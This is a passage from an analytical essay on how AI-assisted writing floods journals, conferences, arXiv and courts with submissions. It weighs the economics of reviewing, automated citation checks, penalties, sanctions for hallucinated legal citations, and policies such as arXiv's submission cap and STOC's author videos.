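| The same, with perfect checks | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| The same, with four times the capacity | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |

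Once submissions exceed capacity, the number of fabrications caught stops rising, so a fourfold increase in submissions causes a sevenfold increase in missed fabrications. Hiring more checkers helps more than making each check perfect. To get back to 50 missed fabrications, the gatekeeper would need four times the capacity and a detection rate of 87.5%.

Even if all 30,000 extra submissions were honest, checkers would reach only a quarter of the 100 fabrications, and about 88 would get past.

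An *f* of 1% is realistic for papers with a fabricated citation, since Ansari reports that about 1% of accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers had one. Nobody has a good figure for invented studies.

In practice, gatekeepers rarely leave three-quarters of submissions unread. They usually ask reviewers to take on more papers and spend less time on each, which catches only slightly more fabrications. If every hour of reading has the same chance of exposing a fabrication that earlier hours missed, a reviewer who normally catches 50% would catch about 16% in a quarter of the time. In the second row of the table, 336 fabrications would then get past reviewers instead of 350.

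Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another journal. If three journals each independently catch half of all fabricated papers, a fabricated paper sent to each in turn has a seven-in-eight chance of going undetected by at least one, though that journal may still reject it as uninteresting.

### How fast submissions are growing

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the monthly number took about eight years to double. It nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per author on 1 October, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers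 that month. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate hardly changed.

The big machine learning conferences are growing faster still. ICML 2025 received 12,107 submissions, not counting desk rejections, according to an official email quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* ICML 2026 received 24,661, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICML, 2026). ICLR 2027 seems to have no official number yet. Hiemstra (2026), an academic, put it at 60,000 in a social media post and shared someone else's claim that this exceeded all earlier years combined.

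| Where | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September only | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 2.0-fold in two years |
| NeurIPS, main track | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3-fold in five years |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 2.0-fold in one year |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | About 60,000 (2027) | 3.1-fold in one year |

The last row may exaggerate the increase, because the 2026 figure leaves out submissions in the wrong format and the 2027 figure may not.

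Journals publish fewer numbers. *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (Chronicle of Higher Education, 2026), an essay by a journal editor, reports that editors in applied linguistics and writing studies have seen submissions double or even triple in a year. These figures come from remarks at conferences, and editors who have seen large increases are probably the most likely to speak up. Springer Nature's submissions grew by about a third in 2025, which may be closer to normal for a large publisher.

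Language models are only part of the explanation. ICLR's programme chairs note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools were good enough to play a real part in research. They write that people can now produce "paper-shaped objects" in fields they don't know, without being able to understand or verify the main claims. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, complain that some people submit many papers that are small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made this worse. However, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that many established trends in scientific language, thinking and collaboration did not change after 2022. These trends concern the features of papers and research teams, so they could continue unchanged while the number of papers rises.

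### How much more people write with a model

The best evidence on output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To recognise machine-assisted writing, the team compared the vocabulary of pre-2023 abstracts with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper whose abstract looked machine-assisted, then compared these authors' output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

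Adopting a model was associated with a 36% increase in output on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase ranged from 24% for arXiv authors whose names and institutions suggested they were native English speakers to 89% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This fits the idea that a model saves the most time for people writing in a second language.

The study can't prove that the models caused the increase. A researcher with several papers to write has more reason to start using a model, and the method can detect that use only once they post a paper. The data also end in June 2024, before models could do much more than help with the writing.

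These gains are too small to explain arXiv's growth since then. At its earlier pace of about 10% a year, arXiv would have grown by about 20% between September 2024 and September 2026. If every author had also begun to produce 36% more, the total would have risen by about 64%, but it rose by 96%. Newer models may save more time, or many of the additional papers may come from people who would not have written one before.

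Not all of this growth is a problem. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's limit, argues that someone with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science. She objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. But if arXiv accepted every submission without expanding moderation, moderators would check a smaller share of them.

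### Why the supply of reviewers lags behind

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four each. If ICLR 2027 receives 60,000 submissions and wants four reviews of each, it would need about 57,000 reviewers at the 2026 workload, or the same people would have to write about 13 reviews each.

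Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, say that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. ICLR's chairs explain why this happens in a growing field. Beginners can write papers, but they often can't yet recognise common mistakes in an experiment or judge whether a finding is new. If a field doubles in size every *T* years and it takes *L* years to learn to review, the share of its members who are qualified is about

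2^(−*L*/*T*),

ignoring those who leave. With four years of training and a doubling every two years, only a quarter are qualified. In a field of constant size, nearly everyone would be, apart from the newest members.

Conferences have tried to solve this by making authors review papers. But about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, so these papers took up reviewers' time without adding any reviewers. The chairs expected a much higher share for 2027. Reviewers accepted these papers at about half the rate of the others, although some were excellent.

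Many people also decline to review. To select its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers, mostly from lists of the best reviewers of past years, and recruited 353. The share who agree to review papers may be higher, because judging workshop proposals is less familiar work.

A conference that recruits more widely gets less experienced people. The NeurIPS chairs said they had to appoint more first-time area chairs (who supervise the reviewers), and that even experienced reviewers struggled with some new topics. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. In the model, both problems lower *s*, so a conference can do less checking than its number of reviewers suggests.

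*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, and that the time of reviewers in the United States alone was worth over $1.5 billion. Assuming six hours per review, the reviews for ICLR 2026 took about 457,000 hours. Reviewers spent most of that time judging whether papers were sound and interesting, not looking for fabrication.

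Reviewers might get through more papers with a model's help. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The result is hard to interpret because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of the others admitted using one in a way their policy forbade. Unchanged scores also don't show whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors.

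### Good prose is no longer a sign of care

An overloaded editor can still do better than picking papers at random if some quick sign shows which ones deserve a closer look. Clear, fluent writing used to be such a sign, because someone who could explain a topic well had usually put work into it, though relying on it was unfair to people writing in a second language.

The economist Michael Spence published a standard model of such signals in 1973, using the example of employers choosing between job applicants. A signal is informative only if it is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones. Suppose that half of all submissions are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones are well written. If an editor sends only the well-written papers to reviewers, 80% of the papers they receive will be strong. If a language model then makes 95% of both kinds well written,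 that share will fall to 50%, no better than if the editor had chosen at random.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a more extreme result. They measured the complexity of each preprint's writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

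Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. Reviewers may instead have recognised the style and marked it down, whatever the quality of the research. In either case, editors can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of good research. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" although the argument underneath isn't quite there.

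The speed of a revision has become less informative too. The *Chronicle* essay describes authors returning complete revisions after one evening. Such speed used to suggest carelessness or an easy request, but now it may only mean that the author used a model.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. This would cancel much of the benefit that models bring to outsiders and non-native speakers, and it would be a poor defence against journals and mills that borrow famous names.

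### What automatic checks change

Software can look up the references in 40,000 papers almost as easily as in 10,000, at a few cents per paper, so for this one check the capacity *k* stops being a limit. The remaining work is to examine the flags:

hours = references × share flagged × minutes per flag / 60.

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of 2 million references and a person needs five minutes to review each flag, the false alarms alone take about 8,300 hours, enough to keep four or five people busy for a year. These inputs are illustrative too, but the real ones are not very different. The arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues examined had an average of 30 references, so September's submissions would contain about 1.2 million. The team's first title search left 4.9% of references unmatched. At five minutes each, reviewing that many would take arXiv nearly 5,000 hours a month.

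Better software can greatly reduce this work. The team's later steps cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, which would mean about 1,600 hours a month, or ten full-time staff. That saving would offset a threefold rise in submissions. But there is a limit to how much software can save, because some of the flags are correct. At the hallucination rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025, September's submissions would contain about 4,700 hallucinated references, and confirming those would take nearly 400 hours even if there were no false alarms.

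The workload is another reason to have authors resolve the flags. Every submission comes with at least one author, so the total time authors have for checking grows with the number of papers, but reviewers' time does not. Having authors resolve flags works for checks they want to pass honestly.

ICLR is trying something similar for errors in the research itself. In September 2026 it gave authors free access to a Google tool that looks for mistakes in a manuscript, and only the authors saw the results. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier trial at ICML. Of the survey respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of the feedback. Authors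 who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, and some of the announcement's authors work at Google, but the tool still did a lot of checking that no reviewer had to do.

### Which checks are getting cheaper

How much work a check takes depends mostly on whether the answer is already in a database or in the document, or someone has to find out what happened in a laboratory or hospital.

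| What the gatekeeper wants to know | What software can do | What people still have to do | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Search databases | Settle the doubtful cases | Very low |
| Is the proof valid? | Check every step of a formal version | Confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's | Low, once a formal version exists |
| Does the source support the claim? | Find the text and compare | Judge disputed cases | Falling |
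| Did the experiment take place? | Look for impossible numbers and reused images | Obtain records, contact witnesses or repeat the work | High and hardly falling |

Mathematical proofs are unusually well suited to checking because a gatekeeper doesn't have to trust whoever produced them. Proof-checking programs such as Lean verify each step, whether a person or a model wrote it. A better model may help a dishonest author find a valid proof, but it won't help them get an invalid one past the program. The main risk is that the formal version proves something slightly different from what the paper says. To catch this, a person has to check only a short statement, which is much faster than checking a long proof. Most papers outside mathematics and computer science contain nothing that such a program could check.

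Checking whether sources support claims used to be impractical at scale. If a person needed 15 minutes per reference, the references in one month of arXiv submissions would take about 300,000 hours. AI reviewers can now read the cited papers, though in the test described earlier even the best one missed more than half of the misrepresented sources in astrophysics papers. Cheaper models would allow gatekeepers to run this check on every paper, but suspected misrepresentations will be harder to resolve than references to papers that can't be found. Nobody seems to have published how much money and time such a check takes in total, including the time people spend on false alarms.

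Checking whether an experiment took place is harder to automate. A journal can require raw data and use software to search it for signs of fabrication, but a model can invent raw data too. To be confident, someone has to ask the hospital whether it treated the patients, inspect the laboratory's records or repeat the experiment. A language model may help draft the enquiry, but it doesn't speed up the hospital's reply or the growth of cells in a repeated experiment. Repeating a study can cost as much as the original did.

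As a rough illustration, suppose such an enquiry takes one person a week and a publisher accepts 500,000 articles a year. Investigating 1% of them would occupy about 110 people, roughly the size of the largest publishers' integrity teams. If the publisher chose the articles at random, it would catch at most 1% of the invented studies. It would catch more if it used quick screening to choose which articles to investigate, but a well-made fake has few signs that screening can detect.

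Editors can also question authors about their work, which takes far less time than an investigation. For ten submissions, an editor-in-chief at TMLR, a machine learning journal, invited the authors to discuss their papers. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about them. All ten papers were already heading for desk rejection, so they are weak evidence about submissions in general. These conversations also still take an expert's time for every paper, and an author may understand an experiment without having done it.

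Even with perfect checks for fabrication, reviewers would still have to judge a paper's correctness and significance. ICLR's chairs distinguish correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, from significance, which they call entirely subjective. Software that does some of the work of checking correctness could give reviewers more time to judge significance. TMLR began an experiment along these lines in July 2026. Each submission gets one AI review, restricted to soundness, alongside the usual human reviews.

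### Whether better models will shrink the problem

A model that looks up every reference before suggesting it would invent very few, so careless fabrication could decline without any effort by gatekeepers. So far it has not. The number of hallucinated references in a year's papers is, roughly,

papers × references taken from a model per paper × share invented × share the author fails to notice.

If models invent half as large a share of their references but people take twice as many references from them, the number of fabricated references stays the same. Authors may also check less carefully as mistakes become rarer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise in fabricated references may have steepened in mid-2024 because models could by then search and assemble citations automatically. They don't test this explanation, but if it is right, more capable tools made the problem worse for a while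 by encouraging people to hand over more of the work.

Before 2023, people who cite hallucinated references had published far less than comparable authors, but by 2025 the gap had closed. Relative to those authors, their output had grown 1.9-fold on arXiv and 3.1-fold on SSRN. Some of this may be an artefact, because someone who writes more papers has more chances to include a fake reference. But if the least careful authors are also gaining the most speed, the average error rate of models will have to fall quickly to keep the total number of fake references constant.

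Newer models are not always more accurate either. In the test of legal drafting described earlier, the share of citations that ChatGPT's default models hallucinated fell to about 1% in mid-2024 but rose back above 6% by late 2025.

A model's error rate depends on how often it lacks the correct answer and how often it answers anyway. Suppose one model has the correct answer to 90% of questions and answers 60% of the rest wrongly, while another has the correct answer to only 40% but answers just 10% of the rest wrongly. Both are wrong on 6% of all questions. An author can also have a model search before it cites anything, which should matter more than how it behaves from memory. The errors that reach journals depend on the models and settings that authors use, and many people use whatever is free.

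Deliberate fabrication won't decline when models become more accurate. Paper mills invent experiments on purpose, and a better model can give them more consistent data, fewer odd phrases and a reference list in which every paper exists. Better models also help gatekeepers, but mills can test their papers with the same checkers and revise them. This helps mills little against reference lookups, because rewriting can't add a nonexistent paper to a publisher's records, but it helps them a lot with invented data.

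The number of such papers also depends on how many people want to buy one. The number of suspected paper-mill products was already doubling every year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Cheaper writing lets a mill lower its prices or keep more of the fee, and either could increase supply. Institutions can reduce demand by making a fabricated paper less valuable to its buyer or by making each attempt at publication more expensive.

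## Penalties, submission limits and proof of work

Gatekeepers who can't catch every fabrication can try to reduce the number submitted by punishing the people they catch, limiting how much each person submits, or demanding evidence that is much easier to supply for honest work than for a fake. Each of these measures also burdens honest people.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty should deter someone who weighs up the risk if

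chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the fabrication.

Suppose a doctor needs one more paper for a promotion worth $20,000 and considers buying it from a paper mill. If journals and employers catch 5% of such papers, the penalty has to cost the doctor more than $400,000 to deter the purchase, and few institutions could impose that. If they catch half, a penalty above $40,000 is enough, and losing a job could easily cost that much. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because the doctor may already have the promotion by the time the journal retracts the paper two or three years later.

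Careless authors don't make this calculation, because they don't know they are submitting a fabrication. They only decide whether to spend time checking. Suppose that checking a reference list takes an hour, that rejection would waste 200 hours of work, and that the conference catches half of the papers with fake references. An author who thinks the chance of a fake reference is one in 1,000 expects to lose 0.1 hours by not checking (0.001 × 0.5 × 200), so skipping the check seems sensible. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is two hours, which is more than the hour that checking would have taken.

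Even a penalty five times as large would not persuade this author to do the check. Learning the true risk would be enough, as would a free tool that cut the check to three minutes.

### Rejections and bans in science

ICLR treats a hallucinated reference as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the paper. For its 2026 conference, it also rejected papers whose authors had used a model extensively without disclosing it. The chairs used AI-text detectors to decide which papers to examine, but acted only if a senior member of the committee found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. This requirement protects honest authors from the detectors' false alarms. Reviewers who posted a review full of false claims could also have their own submission rejected.

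In 2026, ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, which made the penalty harsher. The chairs acknowledged that some authors might have made travel plans. They wrote that a citation claims a relationship between two works, so inventing one compromises the whole document, whether a person or a model did it. If all the papers are resubmitted and each gets three new reviews, reviewers will have to write more than 300 reviews of papers that their colleagues had already judged good enough to publish.

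arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked model output lasts longer. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, announced it in May 2026. Besides hallucinated references, the evidence can be a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). The ban applies to every listed author, and after it ends a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, Economist Writing Every Day explains. All co-authors therefore have a reason to check the references, but one student's mistake can cost a supervisor a year of submissions.

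arXiv's ban is a weak threat if few authors expect to be caught. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. The ban will also affect authors unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references are especially common among small and early-career teams, who may depend more on preprints to make their work known.

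Some authors still submit papers they can't have read carefully. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers with signs of unfinished results. Some had blanks or "TBD" where a result should be. Others had notes stating that the numbers were made up, and one paper had a note under each of five tables describing the values as "simulated placeholder results".

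Shah searched for such wording automatically and then checked the matches by hand. He cautions that the notes don't establish whether anyone used AI or meant to mislead. The twenty papers are a tiny share of roughly 60,000 submissions, though the search could find only papers whose authors had left such wording in. ICLR had been rejecting papers for fabricated content for a year by then, but the threat of rejection has little effect on authors who don't check their own tables before submitting.

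### Should one false citation sink a paper?

ACL and ICLR reject a paper for a single confirmed fake reference, whereas the NeurIPS board said that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica supports the strict view in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog. The post argues that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a conference should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. A conference would reject a paper with one made-up experiment even if the others were sound.

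Her second argument is that machine learning researchers know models invent references, so those who don't check have decided that accuracy is not a priority. She argues that leniency would tempt them to keep taking the risk. Jessica cares more about a clear rule for the future than about whether NeurIPS allows corrections to the 2025 papers. She would ignore small errors and count only references so wrong that an average reader can't work out which paper the author meant.

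The post contains a good example for the other side. A friend of Jessica's, who had done the reading, gave a model a list of correct references just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that didn't exist, listing the friend as a co-author alongside some renowned researchers, and the friend submitted the fabricated reference.

Others think many references matter too little to justify rejecting a paper. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis quotes a colleague who called the hallucinated ones "very much typos" that leave the conclusions unchanged. Spinellis thinks this attitude shows that many citations are perfunctory. A long reference list used to be a sign that the author had studied the literature, but anyone can now produce one in seconds.

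The disagreement depends partly on whether the results in papers with a fake reference are less reliable than those in other papers. If they are, one fake is a useful warning about the rest of the paper. Nobody seems to have tested this, although researchers could rerun the code from both kinds of paper and compare how often it reproduces the published numbers.

Until someone does, a strict rule is easier to defend at submission than after acceptance. If a conference first let authors fix what a checker found, it could reject any paper that still contained a confirmed fake. This would have saved Jessica's friend, and anyone who ignored the warning could hardly claim an honest mistake.

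Penalties can also be unequal without anyone intending it. If authors had let a model write their reviews, AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference, lowered the decision on their own paper by one level, according to an email quoted in the comments on Jessica's post. As a result, 15 papers that would have been accepted as posters were rejected. An author whose paper had earned a more prestigious "spotlight" could still have presented a poster.

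### Court sanctions

The fine in *Mata v. Avianca* was $5,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several much larger sanctions since then.

| Case | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *ByoPlanet v. Gilstrap*, Florida, 2025 | Over $85,000 in the other side's legal fees | Referral for discipline |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, federal appeals court, 2026 | $15,000 per lawyer, over $30,000 in legal fees, double costs | Order sent to the chief judge for possible discipline |
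| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama, 2026 | Over $47,000 in legal fees | Three-month suspension from the district's courts, removal from the case, referral to licensing authorities |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, Alabama, 2026 | Over $55,000 in legal fees | Referral to the state bar, with a recommendation to find the lawyer incompetent to practise |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2026 | $15,500 penalty, over $94,000 in legal fees | Permanent dismissal of the claims |

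Most of this money compensates opponents for the time they spent on the fakes. Clients can also suffer. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* lost their claims for good, although the briefs also broke several other court rules.

Other courts are still much milder. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer working with them, had received the brief at the last minute. In *Couvrette*, by contrast, the local lawyer had to pay 15% of the other side's fees for not participating meaningfully in the case.

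Lawyers can no longer expect judges to accept ignorance of machine-generated fabrication as an excuse. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a February 2026 decision, *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit pointed to the many news stories, training sessions and court decisions on the subject. The court called a brief full of fabricated quotations an abuse of the judicial process and criticised the lawyer for having "misled, evaded" when confronted. It also noted that fabrications now often consist of false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases.

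A sanction from one court can also count against a lawyer in another. Calvert describes a Florida lawyer whom a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned in 2025 over filings that cited eight invented cases. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in another lawsuit, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the Wyoming case.

In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This specific statement could help careless lawyers by reminding them of the risk just before they file. It should also make punishment simpler, since a filing with an invented case now contains a false statement about that case. But lawyers already sign every federal filing, often without thinking about it, and could treat the new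 statement the same way. No one seems to have measured the rule's effect yet.

### Do sanctions deter?

The number of cases suggests that sanctions have not solved the problem. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025. But a rising count doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, and several other changes could explain it:

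- More lawyers and self-represented people use AI, so even a lower error rate could produce more cases. If AI-assisted briefs tripled in number and the share with a fake halved, the number of briefs with fakes would still rise by 50%.
- Opponents and judges now know to look for fakes and may catch a larger share.
- Judges may write about incidents that they would once have handled with a warning.
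- Courts take months to rule, so a decision from early 2026 may concern a brief from 2025.

The first-quarter figure is also a poor test of deterrence because the judges in *Couvrette*, *Rivera* and *Heimkes* all ruled on 30 or 31 March, too late to affect it. The growth of Charlotin's database stopped accelerating after the spring, which would fit deterrence, but his backlog could produce the same pattern.

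Self-represented people account for about 60% of the US cases in the database, and the threats in the table hardly apply to them. They have no licence to lose, and many will never file another lawsuit or hear about anyone else's sanction.

Even the small fines should be large enough to make checking citations worthwhile for lawyers. Suppose that skipping a check of ten citations saves a lawyer two hours, worth $600. In the test of ChatGPT's default models described earlier, an unchecked brief with ten citations had about an even chance of containing a hallucinated one in late 2025. On average, a $5,000 fine then outweighs the saving if opponents or judges catch about a quarter of the briefs with fakes, and a $100,000 penalty does so if they catch just over 1%. Lawyers who still don't check probably underestimate the chance of a hallucinated citation, so raising fines further may achieve less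 than building a checker into the filing system.

A better test would count the fakes in random samples of briefs filed before and after a major sanction, in that court and in others. A similar test could assess Florida's rule, using other states for comparison.

### Limits on how much people submit

A submission cap doesn't require proof of misconduct. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new papers per submitter in a calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap restricts prolific authors, including honest ones, but should help everyone else. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

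The cap did not reduce submissions in its first month. October's 42,000 papers would need only 21,000 people submitting two each, so a cap at this level still allows a large volume of submissions. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit, and a paper mill with many customers could do the same.

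Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, has similarly limited each lead researcher to six grant proposals a year. NIH said some had submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with AI's help. Few researchers had ever exceeded six, so the cap can stop extreme cases while barely affecting most applicants, but it won't reduce the total much. Because proposals mostly describe future work, the cap is meant more to protect reviewers' time than to catch invented results.

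arXiv has also restricted a whole type of paper. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting unpublished review articles, because models had made them so easy to write. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested the reasoning with two AI-text detection methods. Machine-written text was indeed more common in review articles than in other papers. But reviews are a small part of arXiv, and there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, so the restriction affects only about one in seven. Computers & Society, a field where reviews are common, could lose half its papers. The case for the rule is somewhat stronger if the aim is to keep out fake references, since Topaz's team found those more often in biomedical reviews than in other articles.

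ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for ACL's conferences, went further and tied the number of papers it reviews to the number of available reviewers. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), papers must come with a qualified reviewer or chair from October. Papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity.

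In the previous section's example of 40,000 submissions and capacity for 10,000, a lottery would cut the number of fabrications that get past review from 350 to 50, but it would also turn away 29,700 honest papers unread. ACL's version should be less wasteful because many authors will supply their own reviewer, but most of the burden will fall on newcomers who don't know anyone qualified to review. A planned mentorship system should help some of these newcomers qualify later.

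### STOC's videos and public submissions

For its 2027 conference, STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, lets each person be an author of at most five submissions and requires evidence that authors understand their own work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, which gives authors a reason not to submit unfinished drafts. Because submissions are public, reviewers can also put them into a language model without breaching confidentiality.

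Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the main ideas. A paper without one counts as withdrawn. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but have to give the talk themselves. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Recording a talk takes a few hours for someone who understands the paper, while someone who doesn't has to learn a good deal first. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The workload is manageable if they watch only the doubtful ones. The video rule is harder on nervous speakers and people less fluent in English. Without anonymity, unknown authors may also find it harder to get a fair reading. STOC lets authors ask for an exception to any of the rules.

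These policies did not keep submissions down. STOC lists 1,665 papers for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years and a forecast by the organisers of 1,200 to 1,600. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by only 50% and 66%. STOC might have received more without the new rules, and the rules could still improve the quality of what it accepts. The cap affects few people directly, though one author's name appears on five consecutive entries in the list.

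A video is better evidence in mathematics than in laboratory science. Explaining every step of a proof shows most of what the conference needs to check, but a researcher can give an excellent talk about an experiment that never took place.

### Endorsements, fees and raw data

Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the change was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions. The rule has very little effect on established authors, but someone outside a university, or in a country with few arXiv authors, may not know anyone to ask. Total submissions still reached a record in September, and there seems to be no public figure for how many fraudulent submissions the rule prevented. An endorsement is also evidence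 about the person rather than the paper, and paper mills that already sell authorship could start selling endorsements.

Fees would discourage people from submitting papers in bulk. Some economics and finance journals have charged for submissions for many years. At $100 a paper, 60,000 submissions would bring in $6 million. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 100,000 hours of checking, or about 1.7 hours per paper. This budget would grow with the number of submissions, unlike the supply of volunteer reviewers.

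A paper mill can add a $100 submission fee to its price, but a student in a poor country may not be able to pay it. A conference could waive the fee for each author's first paper, or refund it if the references pass a check. Neither change would make an invented experiment easier to detect.

Raw data can help editors detect fabrication. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 on 526 clinical trials submitted to it over about three years. When he had a spreadsheet with each patient's data, he judged that 44% of trials contained false data. When he had only the manuscript, the figure was 2%. The journal hadn't asked for spreadsheets at random, so 44% is not an estimate of how common false data are. Still, given the size of the gap, he would probably have missed many of the fabrications without the spreadsheets.

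A request for data can also end a submission before anyone analyzes the data. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of *Molecular Brain*, wrote in 2020 that he had asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts. Authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. He suspected that some of the data had never existed, but authors can have other reasons to withdraw, such as lost files, patient privacy, or a plan to submit to a less demanding journal.

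Honest authors have to clean and anonymise their data, which is hardest for small teams without a data manager. Models can invent a spreadsheet too, but files straight from a microscope or sequencing machine are harder to fake, and a journal can limit its requests for those files to cases where something looks wrong. The best evidence that any of these measures deters submissions is still the 61% fall in one type of submission in the month after Frontiers began to require new data.
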